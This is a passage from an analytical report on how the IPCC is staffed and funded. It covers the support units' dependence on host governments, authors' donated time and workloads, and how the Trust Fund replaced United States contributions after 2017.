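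However, the comparison with the other groups may make the outcome look better than it was. Working Group I took the lead in organising the joint meeting in December, so another unit did some of the work. Any delay would also be hard to spot while governments are still arguing about when the reports are due.

### Depending on one host

Working Group III could lose nine tenths of its staff at once because one agency in one country managed the contract for nearly all of them. The Panel had elected Calvin but had no say over the contract. The American arrangement in 2010 wasn't much safer, because NSF and the other agencies decided each year how much to pay. The agreement called for a review before they set the second year's amount.

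The task force's unit has the same weakness. Pakistan now hosts part of it, but it has depended on Japan's payments for decades. If Japan stopped paying, replacing its 2024 payment would take about a quarter of what the Trust Fund received in 2025. Nothing suggests that Japan intends to stop, although its payment in Swiss francs is about half what it was in 2010.

Under Working Group III's new arrangement, nine governments support the unit and its staff work in several countries, so no single government except perhaps Germany could do as much damage as the United States did. This makes the office awkward to run, with the head of science in Germany, a senior colleague in Malaysia and the people who run the portal in Singapore. A government designing a new unit probably would not choose this arrangement, but it might reasonably ask two or three others to share the cost from the beginning.

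Paying in advance also helps, as it did with the American money for Malaysia. A host could put the first year or two of a unit's costs in the Trust Fund, earmarked for that unit, and top up the balance each year. This would give the IPCC time to find a replacement if the host changed its mind. However, the host would lose some control over the money, and governments that prefer to give staff and premises may not want to pay cash.

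### Units in richer and poorer countries

The two co-chairs of a working group have equal standing, but in 2024 the offices supporting Working Group III's co-chairs had very unequal staffing. The Washington office had the head of the unit, the head of science and three other staff, as well as the specialists in Asheville. The Kuala Lumpur office had one permanent administrator and relied on temporary staff and volunteers from the university when Malaysia hosted the scoping meeting.

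Malaysia's office also depended on other governments. According to the working group's reports, most of its funding came through an agreement with donor countries, the first of which were the United States, Norway and New Zealand. The developing-country co-chair therefore relied on the same government as her American colleague, and on two smaller donors. Australia and Sweden have since joined the agreement.

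The IPCC could reduce this imbalance by paying for such offices from the Trust Fund. At CHF 904,508 a year each, one office in a developing country for each of the four bodies would cost CHF 3.6 million a year, almost as much as the Trust Fund received in 2025. The Panel has so far relied on earmarked gifts instead. That suits donors who want to support a particular office, but the co-chair has to look for money while running an assessment. In January 2025 Working Group III was already "working to broaden the donor base".

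Some developing countries, such as China and Singapore, can presumably afford to host a unit if they want one. The cut in American support has also narrowed the gap inside Working Group III, because the larger office closed. The working group's account of its unit no longer mentions Washington, and Kuala Lumpur now has a senior scientist.

### Whether a host can influence the text

Since the host employs the staff, it might try to shape a report through them. GAO found that the units "play a leadership role" in the content of expert meetings and reports as well as in running them. The staff edit chapters, handle reviewers' comments and help to sort nominations. If one of them favoured an expert or softened a paragraph to please the employer, few outsiders would notice.

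The conditions that GAO describes for the American money in 2010 are financial and administrative, and they give no sign that the government was trying to influence the drafts. UCAR needed NSF's written approval before spending more than $100,000 on services or equipment outside the budget, and NSF was supposed to review UCAR's work every year. NSF didn't complete the 2010 review until September 2011, after it had decided on the next year's funding. GAO complained that the agencies were supervising the money too loosely. But GAO examined accounts and procedures, and did not compare the drafts with what the American government wanted in them.

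The IPCC's main protection is that the staff make few final decisions. A working group's co-chairs and vice-chairs, who come from several countries, choose its authors. Working Group III has nine co-chairs and vice-chairs from nine countries, and its authors and review editors include people of 79 nationalities. A host would therefore find it hard to fill the report with its own experts. But the working group brought in these authors after the American staff had stopped work, so their range of nationalities is little evidence of what a unit under pressure from its government might do.

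The review editors are another protection. Each chapter has two, who take no part in writing it, and one of them is independent of the working group. This safeguard has been weaker in practice than in principle. After errors were found in the 2007 reports, the InterAcademy Council, a body representing national academies of science, reviewed the IPCC's procedures in 2010. It found the overall structure sound, but its recommendations included two on how authors respond to reviewers and how the IPCC ensures they consider comments adequately. The IPCC was carrying these out when GAO reported a year later.

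The council also asked for a strict conflict-of-interest policy for everyone directly involved in preparing the reports, and the IPCC had drafted one by 2011. It now budgets CHF 15,000 a year for advice on such conflicts. This kind of policy works better against private interests, such as shares in an energy company, than against loyalty to an employer. The IPCC can't disqualify people for drawing a government salary, because it depends on governments to pay them.

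Finally, governments can change the summary only if the authors agree. Aditi Mukherji, a coordinating lead author for AR6, told The Telegraph India that "authors hold the final pen" and refuse scientifically inaccurate changes. She was describing delegates in an approval process she took part in. Her account is still relevant to hosts, because the authors would also have to accept any sentence that a unit had slanted, and they know the chapter better than the unit's staff do.

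Events in 2025 suggest that a host government has more power to stop work than to direct it. The United States removed most of a working group's staff within days, but this did not affect the outline that the Panel approved two weeks later. Merner pointed out that by staying away, the United States had left other countries to settle the outlines. Hosting a unit is also an expensive way to try to influence the wording, since any member government can contest a sentence in the approval session whether or not it pays for a unit.

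## Recruiting authors whose employers donate their time

Host governments pay for the staff who organise the reports, but employers donate the authors' time. The IPCC therefore needs scientists who want the work and employers who will tolerate it, and it finds most of these scientists through governments.

### Nomination and selection

The Secretariat invited member governments, observer organisations and Bureau members to nominate authors for AR7 on 7 March 2025, according to a later IPCC letter (2025). Britain called for applicants four days later, and its energy department asked for a form and a CV of up to four pages by 10 April (UK government, *IPCC Seventh Assessment Report (AR7)*, 2025).

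Adam Standring, a sociologist who has interviewed dozens of IPCC authors, told Tandon (2023, *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades*) that some governments simply collect CVs, while others make their own selection first. In some countries, he said, a candidate has to be "friendly" to the government. Observer organisations can also nominate experts, without going through a ministry.

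The Bureau makes the final choice. It considers expertise, range of views, geography, sex and previous IPCC experience, and also looks for people from groups that use the reports, such as city planners. In August 2025 the IPCC announced that it had appointed 664 of 3,771 nominees, about 18 per cent. The IPCC therefore has no general shortage of volunteers, though the total doesn't show whether it had enough in every discipline and region.

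| | AR6 | AR7 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors and review editors appointed | 721 | 664 |
| Countries | More than 90 | 111 |
| From developing countries and economies in transition | 44% | 51% |
| Women | 33% | 46% |

In *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*, an analysis for Carbon Brief, Tandon (2025) counted AR7 authors from 90 countries and found that 42 per cent work at institutions in the global south. The IPCC's figures are higher, probably because they reflect citizenship. Half of the authors are citizens of global-south countries. Place of work matters for funding because the employer donates the time. By this measure, Britain has 59 authors, more than any other country, and 28 of them are citizens of other countries.

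### What each role involves

Each chapter of Working Group I's report for AR6 had two or three coordinating lead authors and 12 to 15 lead authors, according to *IPCC Working Group I Sixth Assessment Report Authors' Survey* (Connors, Pirani and colleagues, 2023). Lead authors write particular sections, but they and the coordinating lead authors are jointly responsible for the whole chapter, according to the IPCC (2024). Two or three review editors also help find reviewers and advise the authors on disputes.

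The report had 31 coordinating lead authors, 167 lead authors and 36 review editors. It ran to 2,392 pages and cited about 13,500 works, or about 12 pages and 68 cited works for each coordinating or lead author. These authors also had to read papers that the report didn't cite.

Authors can bring in contributing authors for a figure, a few paragraphs or an assessment of a narrow topic, without nomination or selection by the Bureau. The Working Group I report had 615 of them, 135 of whom were already among its authors and were helping with another chapter.

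Reviewing is open to more people. For the second draft of the special report on cities, anyone with relevant expertise could register until 26 June 2026 and send comments until 3 July. The American Geophysical Union (AGU), a scientific society, has taken over part of the US government's role in finding authors. Its *USAA-IPCC Calls for Experts* requires American reviewers to keep the draft confidential and bars them from uploading it to AI tools. The IPCC later publishes reviewers' names and comments.

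Reviewing can take an afternoon, but responding to the reviews takes the authors far longer. They have to answer every comment in writing, including spelling corrections and complaints about passages they have since deleted.

### How much time authors give

Authors commit to years of work. The Bureau selected Working Group I's authors for AR6 in January 2018, and they first met that June. Governments approved the summary in August 2021, but many authors kept checking the text until production ended in July 2022.

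The number of hours is much less certain. Inside Climate News reports that researchers volunteer "hundreds of hours", but this is a journalist's phrase, not a measurement. Connors and colleagues, who ran their survey from the working group's own support unit and Bureau, got replies from 152 of 234 authors and review editors. They report a growing workload and periods of extreme pressure, but their main findings don't include a figure for hours.

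Day and Meadows (2026), in *The Reality of IPCC Authors in the 6th Assessment Cycle*, interviewed authors from all three working groups. The interviewees attributed their lack of time partly to the difficulty of synthesising a large literature in teams spread around the world. Such interviews are a good way to find out what slows the work, but they can't show how much work there is.

The InterAcademy Council's 2010 review drew on similar evidence. Its committee heard presentations in open session, spoke to past and present Bureau members, and circulated a questionnaire widely (IPCC, 2018). The council published the replies without names in *Responses to the IAC Questionnaire*. In *IPCC report card*, a post on the climate science blog RealClimate, Gavin (2010) welcomed the review's ideas for reducing the rapidly growing burden of answering comments.

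The most detailed account of working hours comes from a chapter scientist, one of the junior researchers who help the authors. This person described working from ten in the morning until ten at night, and 12 to 14 hours a day, including weekends, between January and March. These were one person's worst months, so they are not a reliable guide to the hours that several hundred authors work.

### A rough value for the donated time

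Any monetary estimate requires assumptions about time and pay. A low estimate could be based on reading "hundreds of hours" as 300, or about two months of full-time work, at a cost to the employer of CHF 6,000 a month in salary and related charges. A high estimate could be based on one day a week for the 38 months between Working Group I's first meeting and the approval of its report in AR6, or about eight months of full-time work, at CHF 12,000 a month.

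| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Authors and review editors in AR7 | 664 | 664 |
| Months of full-time work each | 2 | 8 |
| Employer's cost per month | CHF 6,000 | CHF 12,000 |
| Total for the three reports | CHF 8.0 million | CHF 63.7 million |
| Per year, spread over 38 months | CHF 2.5 million | CHF 20.1 million |

The Trust Fund spent CHF 6.9 million in 2025. The donated time would be worth a little over a third of that each year in the low case and almost three times as much in the high case.

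The total depends most on how many months each author works. Going from two months to eight at the lower salary raises it to CHF 31.9 million, while doubling the salary for two months' work raises it only to CHF 15.9 million. At CHF 9,000 a month, halfway between the two salaries, one more month from every author adds CHF 6.0 million, nearly as much as the Trust Fund spends in a year. Two months is probably too little for a coordinating lead author but may be about right for a review editor.

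The estimate excludes work by reviewers, chapter scientists, contributing authors and those who wrote the other reports in the cycle. Including contributing authors wouldn't change the total much. About 440 of Working Group I's contributing authors in AR6 were not authors on any of the three main reports, and a week's work from each would add about 100 months, worth between CHF 0.6 million and CHF 1.2 million.

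These sums are also closer to the cost of buying the authors' time than to what their employers lose. When a professor answers review comments on a Sunday, the professor gives up time with family, but the university pays nothing extra. An organisation paying authors for their hours would have to pay for that weekend work as well.

### Why employers agree

Most of what is known about whether employers benefit comes from IPCC authors, who have an obvious interest in believing that they do. Where the authors work also gives some clues. Tandon lists 19 institutions with at least five AR7 authors. CGIAR, an international network of agricultural research centres, has 13, Imperial College London 11 and the University of Cape Town 10. If no author is counted twice, the 19 institutions have 126 authors, nearly a fifth of all AR7 authors.

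For some of these institutions, assessing climate research is close to their ordinary work. Keywan Riahi told Carbon Brief that joining his first IPCC report in the 1990s was "very natural" because his institute, the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, was leading it. The institute has seven AR7 authors. Weather services such as the UK Met Office and the China Meteorological Administration, which have five each, need to follow the same literature for their own work.

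Most other employers have only a few authors, which keeps the cost to each employer low. Even in the high case, an author costs an employer CHF 96,000 over more than three years. That may be a very small expense for a large university, but the author's students and colleagues will probably notice that the author has less time for them.

The IPCC doesn't pay its authors, and some of the employers who do may have a stake in what the reports contain. The King Abdullah Petroleum Studies and Research Center in Saudi Arabia has five AR7 authors. Of the 13 authors registered with Saudi institutions, one works for the oil company Saudi Aramco, and only five are Saudi citizens. The IPCC checks all the authors it appoints for conflicts of interest, and chapter teams of fifteen or more limit any one member's influence.

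Authors gain reputation, contacts and early knowledge of their field. José Marengo, a Brazilian climate scientist who has worked on eight IPCC reports, called it "very heavy work" but worth it for the papers and people he came across. Carbon Copy, reporting on a survey about gender in the IPCC, said that appointment as a lead author or review editor brings international recognition and academic standing. Universities share in this prestige, which helps to explain why they tolerate the lost hours.

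These benefits depend on getting credit. A chapter's citation lists the coordinating lead authors and lead authors but leaves out contributing authors and chapter scientists, even if they did much of the work.

### Who can afford to take part

A scientist's chance of taking part depends partly on how easily the employer can spare them. The Trust Fund's travel support doesn't cover the cost of having a colleague take over a lecturer's classes or keep a laboratory running. Four supported journeys cost CHF 16,000 at the standard rate, while eight months of an author's time would cost an employer CHF 48,000 even at the lower salary.

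It is hard to establish how much teaching load matters. Connors and colleagues compared authors by role, experience, language, sex and country, but not by how much they teach. Their survey also underrepresented Africans, who are the most likely to be affected. Africans made up 9 per cent of the authors and review editors but only 3 per cent of respondents.

Unequal resources are most evident in the contrast between the people the Bureau selects and the people authors recruit themselves. The table shows where each group came from for Working Group I's AR6 report.

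| Region | Authors and review editors | Contributing authors |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 39% | 53% |
| North and Central America and the Caribbean | 15% | 21% |
| Asia | 21% | 12% |
| Africa | 9% | 2% |

The United States had 105 contributing authors and Britain 79, against 26 for China and 9 for Brazil. Authors presumably asked people they already knew, in institutions that could spare them. Recruiting contributing authors, the usual remedy when a chapter runs short of labour, therefore undoes part of the balance that the Bureau created. Scientists from poorer countries sometimes apply through an institution in the global north, which IPCC scientists have told Carbon Brief is often easier.

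Women have come much closer to parity in numbers. The first assessment had roughly 100 authors, of whom only eight were women, and none of those eight worked on Working Group I's report. In AR7 women are 46 per cent of all authors and just under 52 per cent in Working Group II. In most reports from AR4 to AR6, however, women made up a smaller share of coordinating lead authors than of lead authors. A co-chair told Carbon Brief that "strong, dominant, often male voices" tend to take over meetings. The survey that Carbon Copy reported on also found that women in climate science carry more family responsibilities, which matters because IPCC work runs into evenings and weekends.

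Language is a further constraint. Working Group I's AR6 report cited only about 11 non-English works, although a fifth of the authors who answered the question said that their chapter had considered such literature. Authors whose only working language was English were more likely than others to say this. Connors and colleagues suggest that they may have assumed that others on their chapter were reading it.

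Access to papers is also uneven. UNEP offers authors from developing countries a library service, but only 3 per cent of respondents had used it. Most said their own institutions gave them enough access. One European lead author thought the service inadequate and reported that others had experienced severe problems. For AR7, AGU has opened its whole catalogue to IPCC authors, according to Knowledgespeak's *AGU offers complete access to publications for IPCC authors*.

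Replacing lead author and chapter meetings with video calls would probably save travel money but disadvantage the people it was meant to help, those who can't leave their jobs for a week. When the pandemic forced Working Group I to work online, about three quarters of survey respondents saw some advantage in it, but authors from developing countries were much less likely to do so than others. Some authors had to take part in the middle of the night, and authors strongly preferred to hold lead author and chapter meetings in person.

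### Chapter scientists

Chapter scientists manage references, edit text, prepare figures and keep track of review comments. *Early Career Researchers*, a chapter in a 2022 book on the IPCC edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme, argues that chapter scientists can lighten senior authors' workload and improve the assessment. Chapter scientists' own accounts suggest that much of this work moves to people with less power to refuse it.

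Working Group I had 29 chapter scientists for AR6. It paid for their travel when necessary, but the coordinating lead authors had to find the money for their time. Coordinating lead authors with large grants could therefore bring a chapter scientist, but those without a grant might have to compile the reference list themselves on top of a heavy timetable. All 29 chapter scientists worked at the same institution as one of their coordinating lead authors, and only six were in developing countries.

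The support unit surveyed the chapter scientists in March 2022 and received 15 replies, as the IPCC reported that year. Nine of the 15 did the job part-time on top of a full-time postdoctoral contract, so most respondents were paid a salary for other work. Only one had a full-time contract as a chapter scientist. One wrote that the long days and nights "took a severe toll on my physical and mental health".

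Nine respondents would still recommend the role, mostly for the contacts and knowledge it brought them, and five would not. Five people clearly said they had gone beyond their terms of reference, and four of them were unlikely to recommend it. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that the job is bearable only when it is defined and limited. One respondent had been the main author responsible for a topic, which is a lead author's job. Of the 29, the IPCC credited 20 as contributing authors on their chapters, but none appeared in the chapter's citation for work as a chapter scientist.

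### Too much to read and too many comments

The volume of work has grown much faster than the number of authors. Connors and colleagues write that between AR4 in 2007 and AR6 in 2021 the climate literature grew by more than 500 per cent and review comments by more than 260 per cent, while author teams grew by only 140 per cent. These figures probably express AR6 as a percentage of AR4, not the increase, because Tandon counts 165 Working Group I authors in AR4 and 233 in AR6, a rise of 41 per cent.

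On that reading, the literature was about five times as large in AR6 as in AR4, and there were 2.6 times as many comments. Each author would then have faced about three and a half times as many papers and nearly twice as many comments. The figure for papers is rough and exaggerates the growth, because it comes from the ten journals that Working Group I cited most in AR6, and some of these, such as *Nature Climate Change*, did not exist in 2007.

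More recently, the teams have shrunk. Working Group I went from 255 authors in AR5 to 233 in AR6, and the three working groups together have 8 per cent fewer authors in AR7 than in AR6. Larger teams would need more travel grants and bigger venues, and would be harder to coordinate.

Authors also lose time because reports overlap. One lead author for AR6 would have preferred to start writing after the special report on the oceans came out, because drafting both at once caused inconsistencies. Working Group I's report changed so much between its first and second drafts that many answers to comments on the first were soon obsolete. In AR7, authors have started writing while governments still dispute the deadline. Carl-Friedrich Schleussner, a lead author, told Inside Climate News that this uncertainty can exclude researchers from the global south in particular.

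A later deadline doesn't necessarily mean less work. Working Group I extended its schedule by three months during the pandemic, after consulting the authors. Some thought the chapters improved a great deal, but others were exhausted because they filled the extra months with more meetings and drafting while their other duties piled up.

Some authors stop contributing. A coordinating lead author in Europe complained that a couple of lead authors had "stopped engaging" halfway through, which left more work for everyone else. The IPCC can replace an author who leaves, usually with someone of similar expertise from the same region, but it has little experience with authors who stay on the list but do almost nothing. How often this happens, and why, is hard to learn from an 80-question survey, because authors who drop out are unlikely to answer it. Illness and bereavement played a part during the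 pandemic. A new job or too many other commitments could have the same effect at any time.

### What might reduce the load

The strongest support for paid assistants comes from the people they helped. One coordinating lead author doubted that the chapter could have been finished without its two chapter scientists and wanted the IPCC to find money for such posts. Employing all 29 of Working Group I's chapter scientists at half-time for two years, at CHF 6,000 for a full-time month, would have cost the Trust Fund about CHF 2.1 million. That is more than half of the fund's contributions for 2025, and it would cover only one of the three working groups. Still, central funding would let a coordinating lead author in Nairobi hire on the same terms as one in Paris.

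Other scientists can also summarize the literature beforehand. Among the authors who answered, 72 per cent had found reviews by the wider research community helpful, and 65 per cent wanted more of them. These reviews leave authors less to read, but someone still has to write them, usually on a university salary. Only 18 per cent had carried out systematic reviews, which use a fixed, repeatable method to find and select papers. This method reduces the risk that authors mostly cite work they already know, but it requires training, and one coordinating lead author wanted training in how to automate it.

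Several authors suggested in a survey that software could help to sort papers, group similar comments and translate studies. The ban on uploading drafts to AI tools would still allow people to screen published papers with software. But the IPCC's experience with a simpler program was discouraging. Working Group I trained review editors to use a tool for analysing comments, and the only respondent who mentioned it when answering the questions on review had found it too much trouble.

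The authors agreed more readily on replacing the spreadsheets they used to answer comments. Several people would work on copies of the same file, and someone then had to merge the copies, which sometimes contained duplicate answers. An online system would avoid this. The working group had ruled out Google's spreadsheets because of security concerns and because some authors couldn't use Google's products.

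Some chapter teams tried answering comments in two stages, with a quick "accepted" or "rejected" first and a full reply once the text was final, but it was sometimes hard to get authors to go back and write the full replies. Others proposed dropping written answers to editorial comments, or to all comments on the first draft. This would save many hours, but several authors defended the present rule because it makes the report more robust and lets outsiders see how authors dealt with criticism. Dropping only the replies to editorial comments would reduce either benefit very little.

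A shorter report would reduce the reading and the comments. Some authors wanted to cover only new findings and gaps instead of updating every topic. Yet 38 per cent wanted the next Working Group I report to integrate subjects further, which requires more coordination. Others regretted not having time to treat more topics. Authors couldn't shorten the report much by themselves, because governments negotiate the outlines. Some proposed alternatives, such as annual updates, might leave authors with no quiet years.

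Day and Meadows recommend training, and many Working Group I authors asked for it to start earlier. But several respondents asked for guidelines that already existed, so adding more guidance doesn't always help.

### American authors after the government withdrew

The State Department nominated American experts and supported their travel to IPCC meetings until February 2025. Some American universities could still nominate people because they were registered as IPCC observers. Ten institutions, including Princeton, Yale and Rutgers, formed the US Academic Alliance for the IPCC in March 2025, soon after the government decided not to attend the Panel's session in Hangzhou (Axios, *Universities team up to get U.S. scientists into IPCC*, 2025). AGU hosts the alliance.

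The alliance had only weeks before the deadline in April. It submitted more than 280 nominations (AGU gives both 282 and 284). The Bureau appointed 55 authors who work in the United States, more than in any other country except Britain. If the alliance had nominated all 55, its success rate would have been just under 20 per cent, close to the average for all nominees. In December 2025 it nominated another 33 experts for the report on carbon dioxide removal.

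The United States had 74 authors in AR6, about 10 per cent of the total, and its share has since fallen to 8 per cent. The American share had already dropped from almost 30 per cent in the first assessment as other countries joined, so the withdrawal does not account for the whole decline.

Inside Climate News reported that about 50 American authors and reviewers were taking part in spring 2026. In January AGU had counted more than 70, but its count included American citizens and US-based experts in other roles, such as committee members. Judging by both counts, most of those appointed seem to have stayed.

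Money for travel was less certain at first. AGU told potential nominees in a presentation that the alliance was not committing to pay for travel or subsistence. Gurney, an American scientist who attended the cities report's meeting in Osaka in March 2025, was prepared to pay his own way, according to Inside Climate News' *Some US Scientists Stick with the IPCC Despite the Administration Pulling Out*. AGU and the alliance have since raised funds for authors' travel. The cities report's five American authors have used philanthropic money to attend in person, according to Inside Climate News' *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work*.

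Private donors could afford to send the authors to meetings. At the IPCC's standard rate of CHF 4,000 per person, sending all 55 to one meeting would cost CHF 220,000, and four meetings would cost CHF 880,000. Universities are still donating the authors' time, which is worth more than that on all but the lowest assumptions.

The alliance could not do the same for federal scientists, because their employer had withdrawn its consent. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the US weather and ocean agency, has supplied more authors since 1990 than any other institution, according to Tandon. It had eight in AR6 and has one in AR7, whom the IPCC lists as affiliated "until April 30, 2025 – then retired".

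## Raising voluntary contributions and replacing United States money after 2017

In 2025 private donors could take over paying the American authors' fares because the sums were small. The Trust Fund had a harder problem in 2017, when the United States, by far its largest donor, contributed nothing. Other donors made up the loss within the year and later gave far more than the fund had lost. Yet the papers written at the time describe a fund about to run out of money. Much of the contrast between those papers and the contributions comes from how the IPCC budgets and records its money.

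### A few large donors

The IPCC lists CHF 177.2 million in total contributions to the Trust Fund from 1989 to June 2025. This excludes Japan's payments for the task force's support unit and some early American money for translation and publishing.

| Donor | Total (CHF million) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 53.4 | 30% |
| European Union | 12.6 | 7% |
| Secretariat of the UN climate convention | 12.5 | 7% |
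| Germany | 12.1 | 7% |
| France | 11.3 | 6% |
| Norway | 9.7 | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 7.9 | 4% |
| Canada | 6.2 | 4% |
| Japan | 6.1 | 3% |
| All others | 45.4 | 26% |

Only 62 countries appear in the list. The other 133 members, or 68 per cent, have never paid anything. Thirty-four of the 62 have given less than CHF 100,000 each over the whole period. Their combined total is about CHF 960,000, roughly half of what the United States paid in 2016.

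Wealth explains only part of this. China has given less than Hungary. Saudi Arabia has given CHF 16,500, all of it before 2005, and India and Brazil have given nothing. Counting only cash contributions is unfair to India and China, which have both helped to host support units, but hosting a unit doesn't pay for delegates to travel from countries such as Mali.

The long-run American share also understates how much the IPCC depended on the United States when the money stopped. In 2016 the United States gave CHF 1.96 million of the CHF 4.38 million contributed, or 45 per cent.

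### The year without American money

The Trust Fund was in difficulty before it had to replace United States money. In 2017 the German government reviewed the audits and found that the funds WMO held for the IPCC had fallen from CHF 13.4 million in 2010 to CHF 6.6 million in 2015, according to its notes in the IPCC's *Collated comments from members of the Ad Hoc Task Group* (2017). The United States had paid about CHF 2 million in each of those years. The balances may include a separate scholarship fund, as the equivalent figure does today, but the decline is clear enough.

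In April 2016 the Panel had already noted a decline in the number of contributors and the level of contributions, and had asked the Chair and the Secretariat to start a fundraising campaign. In March 2017, at its session in Guadalajara, it set up a task group on financial stability, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28–31 March 2017* (2017).

By the summer, governments were nervous about the United States in particular. In its comments on the task group's first draft, Canada wanted the draft to acknowledge the uncertainty about the IPCC's top contributor. The IPCC's accounts to 30 June showed no American contribution. *All Levels of Governments Must Support the IPCC*, a blog post by the campaign group Citizens' Climate Lobby Canada, reports that President Trump suspended funding for the IPCC and the UN climate convention in August. The Senate's Appropriations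 Committee voted on 7 September to restore the funding, but the House of Representatives had sided with the president. The United States made no payment that year.

The IPCC lost only money. Other governments hosted all the support units at the time, so the working groups kept their staff, and the United States continued to host part of the data centre. In 2025, by contrast, Working Group III lost staff when NASA ended the contract for its support unit.

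Fundraising had gone badly until then. According to the IPCC's *Resource Mobilization* (2017), the Trust Fund had recorded CHF 992,670 in the first half of the year against a target of CHF 8.3 million. The IPCC was trying to raise CHF 54.9 million over the sixth assessment cycle, and it projected that the cash balance would turn negative before the cycle ended.

When the Panel met in Montreal in September, the task group's co-chairs warned that reserves of about CHF 6 million could be gone by the end of the year. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 6–10 September 2017* (2017) lists CHF 1.9 million received by the fund and another CHF 1.8 million pledged by governments. The reserves would run out only if the fund spent its full budget of CHF 8.3 million and none of the pledges arrived, and neither was likely. In its own decision, the Panel put the gap for 2017 at CHF 1.8 million.

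Several donors responded to the warning immediately by promising more money. Canada said it would double its yearly contribution until 2022, and the Netherlands said it would double its own to €100,000. Norway expected to more than double its payment in 2018, and Japan and Britain also announced increases. The European Union planned a grant of €1.7 million by the end of the year and €4 million over the following three years.

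Donors kept most of the promises that can be checked against later accounts. Japan's contribution rose from CHF 162,000 to CHF 243,000 in 2018, and Norway's nearly tripled. Canada averaged about CHF 223,000 a year from 2018 to 2022, twice its 2016 payment. The EU's money took longer to appear in the accounts. The IPCC booked CHF 2.1 million from the EU from 2017 to 2020 and CHF 5.7 million in the next three years. One reason may be that the IPCC books a conditional grant only when it has met the conditions.

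The largest promise came in November at the UN climate conference in Bonn, where President Emmanuel Macron committed France to contributing substantially to the Trust Fund throughout the sixth cycle. According to the IPCC's *Resource Mobilization* (2018), the heads of WMO and UNEP also hosted a lunch there for ministers, at which several governments made commitments, and the IPCC's Chair, Hoesung Lee, and its Secretary, Abdalah Mokssit, met senior representatives of at least 21 countries. At a summit in Paris in December, the president of Mexico joined Macron in calling for sustained funding.

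These meetings had mixed results. Russia promised CHF 300,000 in 2018, its first contribution. Mexico, which had given CHF 44,224 in nearly thirty years, gave CHF 476,711. Spain resumed the payments it had stopped after 2010. But 10 of the 21 countries, among them India, Brazil and Algeria, had paid nothing by June 2025.

### Whether 2017 was a bad year

The IPCC's accounts differ on whether its income rose or fell in 2017. In March 2018 the IPCC reported that booked income, which counts contributions in the year the donor promises them, had fallen from CHF 4.36 million in 2016 to CHF 3.56 million in 2017. Its later tables show a rise from CHF 4.38 million to CHF 4.62 million.

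The later tables count as 2017 income some money that the first version left out. They add CHF 303,785 that Britain had promised for the next two years, CHF 286,117 from the EU that the IPCC had at first excluded as conditional, and CHF 219,954 that Canada paid in 2018. The rise in recorded income is therefore partly due to timing.

Cash receipts are a better test. The IPCC's list of individual payments for 2017 adds up to CHF 5.14 million, or CHF 5.07 million without two payments that arrived early in 2018. For 2016, the notes to the contributions table imply cash receipts of about CHF 4.7 million. So the Trust Fund took in somewhat more money in 2017, when the United States paid nothing, than in 2016.

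According to the later tables, contributions from contributors other than the United States rose from CHF 2.42 million to CHF 4.62 million. Four governments account for about two thirds of the increase.

| Donor | Booked for 2016 (CHF) | Booked for 2017 (CHF) |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 138,961 | 597,422 |
| Norway | 57,887 | 454,782 |
| Sweden | 80,000 | 392,990 |
| Switzerland | 100,000 | 365,000 |

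The Netherlands, Ireland and Monaco, which had given nothing in 2016, each gave between CHF 90,000 and CHF 163,000. The number of contributing countries rose from 21 to 29, but Belgium's contribution fell by two thirds, and Australia's fell from CHF 157,476 to CHF 14,597.

The British figure overstates the response because it covers three years. Britain paid CHF 293,636 in 2017, about double what it paid the year before. Sweden also gave more, but by 2018 its contribution was back to CHF 115,000. Not all the new money can have been a response to the suspension in August, because WMO had nearly doubled its contribution in February and Sweden made its largest payment in May. The campaign that began in 2016 probably brought in some of it.

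Midyear totals were also a poor guide to the year's final total. More than two fifths of the cash for 2017 arrived in November and December, including CHF 611,085 from Norway in a single payment. When the Secretariat reports to the Panel in September, its figures will therefore nearly always look alarming.

The Trust Fund spent CHF 5.52 million of the CHF 8.34 million budget the Panel had approved. The Montreal session cost CHF 508,000, less than half the amount budgeted. Cash income fell short of spending by about CHF 0.45 million, compared with roughly CHF 0.2 million in 2016. The reserves covered the difference, and the fund began 2018 with CHF 5.35 million.

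Some governments noticed that the budgets made the fund's finances look worse than they were. Germany pointed out that the estimates ran about 30 per cent above actual spending and that the fundraising target was another 10 per cent higher. For 2016 the target was CHF 8 million and the budget CHF 7.1 million, but the fund spent CHF 4.9 million. France complained of "systematic overestimation". The inflated figures don't seem to have deterred many donors in 2017, and fear that the fund would run out may even have encouraged some to give.

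The Secretariat also cut the 2018 budget by a net CHF 562,000, to CHF 7.72 million, after host countries agreed to pay for meeting facilities. Poland had suggested skipping sessions that weren't strictly necessary for the assessment. Japan expected no specific output from the session planned for early 2018 and questioned it, but the Panel held the session in Paris.

### How 2018 came to show CHF 13.8 million

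Booked income tripled to CHF 13.77 million in 2018, a figure even more misleading than the one for 2017. Under the accounting standards the IPCC follows, an unconditional promise counts as income in full when the donor makes it. Macron's commitment led to a French promise of CHF 4.66 million, which the IPCC booked in 2018 but France paid in four equal instalments from 2019 to 2022. Denmark made a similar but smaller promise.

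The notes to the contributions table say when donors paid, which makes it possible to work back to the cash.

| Step | CHF million |
|---|---|
| Booked income for 2018 | 13.77 |
| Less France's instalments for 2019–2022 | −4.66 |
| Less Denmark's instalments for 2019, 2021 and 2022 | −1.23 |
| Less later payments by Canada, Russia, South Korea, Singapore and Switzerland | −0.59 |
| Plus money booked in earlier years that arrived in 2018 | +0.71 |
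| Estimated cash received in 2018 | 8.00 |

The result could be up to CHF 0.7 million too high. The EU and Norway paid about that much in 2017 with conditions attached, and the IPCC may have booked it as income in 2018 after meeting the conditions. Cash receipts in 2018 were therefore between CHF 7.3 million and CHF 8.0 million, well below the booked figure but still about 50% more than in 2017.

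Booking several years' money at once also makes income in the following years look low. The table below shows each year's booked income and a cash estimate. The 2017 estimate comes from the list of payments, and the others from the notes.

| Year | Booked income (CHF million) | Of which United States | Estimated cash received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 4.38 | 1.96 | 4.7 |
| 2017 | 4.62 | 0 | 5.1 |
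| 2018 | 13.77 | 0.39 | 7.3–8.0 |
| 2019 | 5.40 | 0.38 | 7.3 |
| 2020 | 4.14 | 0.73 | 5.9 |
| 2021 | 6.65 | 1.31 | 8.0 |
| 2022 | 7.99 | 1.40 | 9.6 |
| 2023 | 8.81 | 1.35 | 8.8 |

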